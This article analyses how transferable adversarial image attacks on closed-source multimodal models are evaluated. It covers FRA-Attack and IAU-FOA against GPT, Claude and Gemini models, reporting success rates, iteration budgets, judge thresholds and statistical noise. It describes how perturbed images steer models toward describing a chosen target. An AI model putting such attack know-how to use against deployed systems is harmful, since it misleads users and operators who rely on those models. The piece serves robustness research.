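The researchers have the victim model describe both the altered image and the target image. GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of about 0.5 or more counts as a success. The resulting success rate is not comparable with a targeted transfer rate on ImageNet, because a description that names the right subject can count as a success even if it gets the details wrong.

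### Two tests of the iteration budget

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, FRA-Attack, on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, IAU-FOA, on six models, two each from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. Both papers use 100 image pairs per model, a perturbation bound of 16 and a step size of 1. The table gives mean success rates in percent.

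| Iterations | FRA-Attack, three models | IAU-FOA, six models |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 29.0 | not tested |
| 100 | 48.7 | 69.5 |
| 300 | 60.0 | 85.5 |
| 400 | not tested | 82.5 |
| 500 | 62.3 | 84.5 |

Jia and colleagues also tested 200 iterations but don't state the mean in their text. The two columns can't be used to rank the attacks, because the victim and surrogate models differ.

FRA-Attack's success rate was 11.3 percentage points lower at 100 iterations than at 300, and IAU-FOA's was 16.0 points lower. At 50 iterations, FRA-Attack's success rate was less than half its final rate. A pixel value can reach the edge of the perturbation bound in 16 steps, so larger perturbations probably explain little of the gains from more iterations.

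Results beyond 300 iterations are mixed. IAU-FOA did worse on all six models at 400 iterations than at 300. At 500, it did better than at 300 on two models, equally well on one and worse on three. Jia and colleagues conclude that going beyond 300 does not consistently help, and Yuan and colleagues consider their attack close to converged at that point. Doubling the perturbation bound to 32 raised FRA-Attack's mean to 80.0%, so the judging method doesn't explain why the attack had levelled off near 60%.

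Momentum and random changes to the input matter here too. Without momentum, FRA-Attack's mean success at 300 iterations fell from 60.0% to 38.0%. Without its changes to brightness and colour, IAU-FOA's fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Both teams ran these tests at only one iteration budget, so the weakened versions may plateau at a lower success rate or just need more iterations.

### How much of the difference is noise?

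FRA-Attack's gain between 300 and 500 iterations amounts to seven more successes in 300 trials. IAU-FOA's loss between 300 and 400 amounts to 18 fewer in 600. Those trials are not independent, because every model sees the same altered images. For n image pairs and m models, the earlier formula for comparing two runs on the same images becomes roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(f-d^2)\,\big(1+(m-1)r\big)}{nm}}$$

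where d is the change in the mean success rate, f is the share of outcomes that change in either direction and r is the correlation between those changes on different models. Neither team reports f or r. The estimates below assume that 5% of outcomes change against the overall trend, which makes f equal to the size of d plus 0.10, and that r is 0.3.

| Attack | Iterations | Change, points | Standard error, points |
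|---|---|---:|---:|
| FRA-Attack | 50 to 100 | +19.7 | 3.7 |
| FRA-Attack | 100 to 300 | +11.3 | 3.3 |
| FRA-Attack | 300 to 500 | +2.3 | 2.6 |
| IAU-FOA | 100 to 300 | +16.0 | 3.1 |
| IAU-FOA | 300 to 400 | −3.0 | 2.3 |
| IAU-FOA | 300 to 500 | −1.0 | 2.1 |

On these assumptions, the gains up to 300 iterations are well outside the noise, but the later changes are not. Yuan and colleagues also report that their results vary by two to three points between random seeds, about as much as their attack gained between 300 and 500 iterations.

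The drop at 400 iterations is the hardest to judge. If no outcome had changed from failure to success, the drop's standard error would be only 1.1 points and the drop would look real. But one unlucky set of altered images could lower the rates on all six models together, so the six declines are not independent confirmations. The partial recovery at 500 is also evidence against steadily worsening overfitting. The data support a plateau near 300 iterations for these two attacks, to within a few points.

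### Where the 300 iterations came from

Yuan and colleagues describe the 300-iteration setting as the public default of M-Attack-V2, an earlier attack and their strongest baseline. Zhao, Liu and Larson had earlier chosen the same number for ImageNet attacks, but neither 2026 paper attributes its setting to that work.

Both teams tested iteration budgets on victim models that also appear in their main results. Yuan and colleagues kept 300 iterations even though 500 scored slightly higher. Jia and colleagues kept the budget with the highest mean and chose three other settings by their results on the same six models, so selection bias may have inflated their result on the 100 pairs.

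The inflation was probably small. IAU-FOA's mean fell from 85.5% on the 100 pairs to 75.0% in the main test on 1,000 pairs, but the two next-best attacks fell almost as far, MPCAttack from 69.0% to 58.9% and M-Attack-V2 from 63.8% to 53.7%. The smaller set was evidently easier for every attack. A random choice of 100 pairs would not usually produce a ten-point gap, so the pairs may not have been a random sample, or the commercial models may have changed between the tests.

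In August 2026, Jia and colleagues ran the attacks on five newer commercial models that had not been used to choose the settings. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% and MPCAttack 45.2%, a wider lead than on the original six models. The lead therefore does not depend on tuning the attack to particular models, although this test reused the image pairs from the main comparison.

Both teams examined their main rivals less closely than their own attacks, running the rivals for 300 iterations without testing whether they were still improving. This matters more where the lead is small, as on Gemini 3 Flash, where FRA-Attack scored 50.8% and M-Attack-V2 scored 47.5%. Running attacks for the same number of iterations also doesn't equalize computation, since IAU-FOA processes five copies of the image through five surrogates at every iteration.

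### What counts as success

The success rate depends heavily on the similarity score required. Yuan and colleagues recalculated FRA-Attack's results on their 1,000 image pairs at four thresholds:

| Victim model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |

Their tables contain exceptions to their claim that the order of the attacks is consistent across thresholds. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRA-Attack beats M-Attack-V2 at a threshold of 0.5 (67.4% to 65.9%) but loses at 0.7 (45.5% to 48.6%). The threshold might also affect where the plateau appears, because an altered image could keep moving closer to the target after passing 0.5. Neither team reports its budget test at a stricter threshold.

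Even with the usual threshold of 0.5, Jia and colleagues count a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, while Yuan and colleagues require a higher score. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous because the instructions to GPT-4o include it both in the band for the same subject and in the band for descriptions that are merely related.

Some apparent successes may not be caused by the attack. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model, four weak attacks scored between 54% and 68% at a threshold of 0.3, but none exceeded 11% on any other model that Yuan and colleagues tested them on. Gemma's descriptions, or GPT-4o's assessment of them, are a more likely cause than the attacks. Running the same procedure on unaltered source images would measure the success rate without an attack, but neither paper reports that control. On the commercial models, the same weak attacks scored 1% or less at a threshold of 0.5, so chance agreement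 probably adds little to the main results.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the attacks without the similarity score, by checking whether the model's response mentioned nouns from the target image's description. They used up to three nouns per target. On 100 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned at least one of the nouns for 92% of FRA-Attack's images and all of them for 28%.

### Repeating a test when the models change

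The two papers report very similar results where they overlap. M-Attack-V2 reached 37.9% on GPT-5.4 in Yuan and colleagues' test and 38.3% in Jia and colleagues'. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reached 62.9% and 63.0%, respectively. The teams used different surrogates, and only Jia and colleagues limited descriptions to 25 words, so the close agreement is partly luck. It still suggests that another team can reproduce such results while the same models are available.

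Comparisons between model versions are much less reliable. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack claims a success rate above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the 2026 papers, the same attack reached only 22% to 23% on GPT-5.4. The newer model may be harder to fool, but differences in the evaluation may also have contributed.

A researcher who wants to know whether 500 iterations beat 300 therefore has to test both budgets on the same victim models at about the same time, because an old 300-iteration result is not a usable baseline if the model has since changed. The judge is also a commercial model, which OpenAI could change or withdraw. Publishing the altered images and the victims' descriptions would at least let others rescore the same descriptions with a different judge.

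### A stricter protocol with short runs

In July 2026 a separate team proposed stricter rules for transfer tests. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that a high untargeted success rate at a bound of 16 may only show that the perturbation damaged the image. They recommend four controls:

- an untargeted test with a bound of only 4
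- a targeted test with a bound of 16
- transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained models of the same architecture
- test inputs that every model handles correctly before the attack

The last control would suit multimodal tests as well, where researchers could first check how the victim describes the unaltered images.

The protocol does not require checking whether an attack has converged. The team used 10 iterations for image classifiers, 40 for defences that clean the image first, and 100 for systems that answer questions about images. In the targeted classifier test at a bound of 16, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, most of the seven attacks succeeded on almost no images when transferred. OPS, which transforms the input, did best, averaging 11.7%.

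Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to weak transfer rather than failed optimisation, because many attacks still succeeded on the surrogate, ResNet-50. But several attacks had not finished optimising on that model. AWT made it predict the target class for only 13.6% of images, BFA for 27.0% and MEF for 61.8%. Plain PGD reached 99.4% on the surrogate and transferred to none of the other models, but it does not randomise the input, and such attacks had gained little from long runs. The other attacks' rates could well be higher after 300 iterations.
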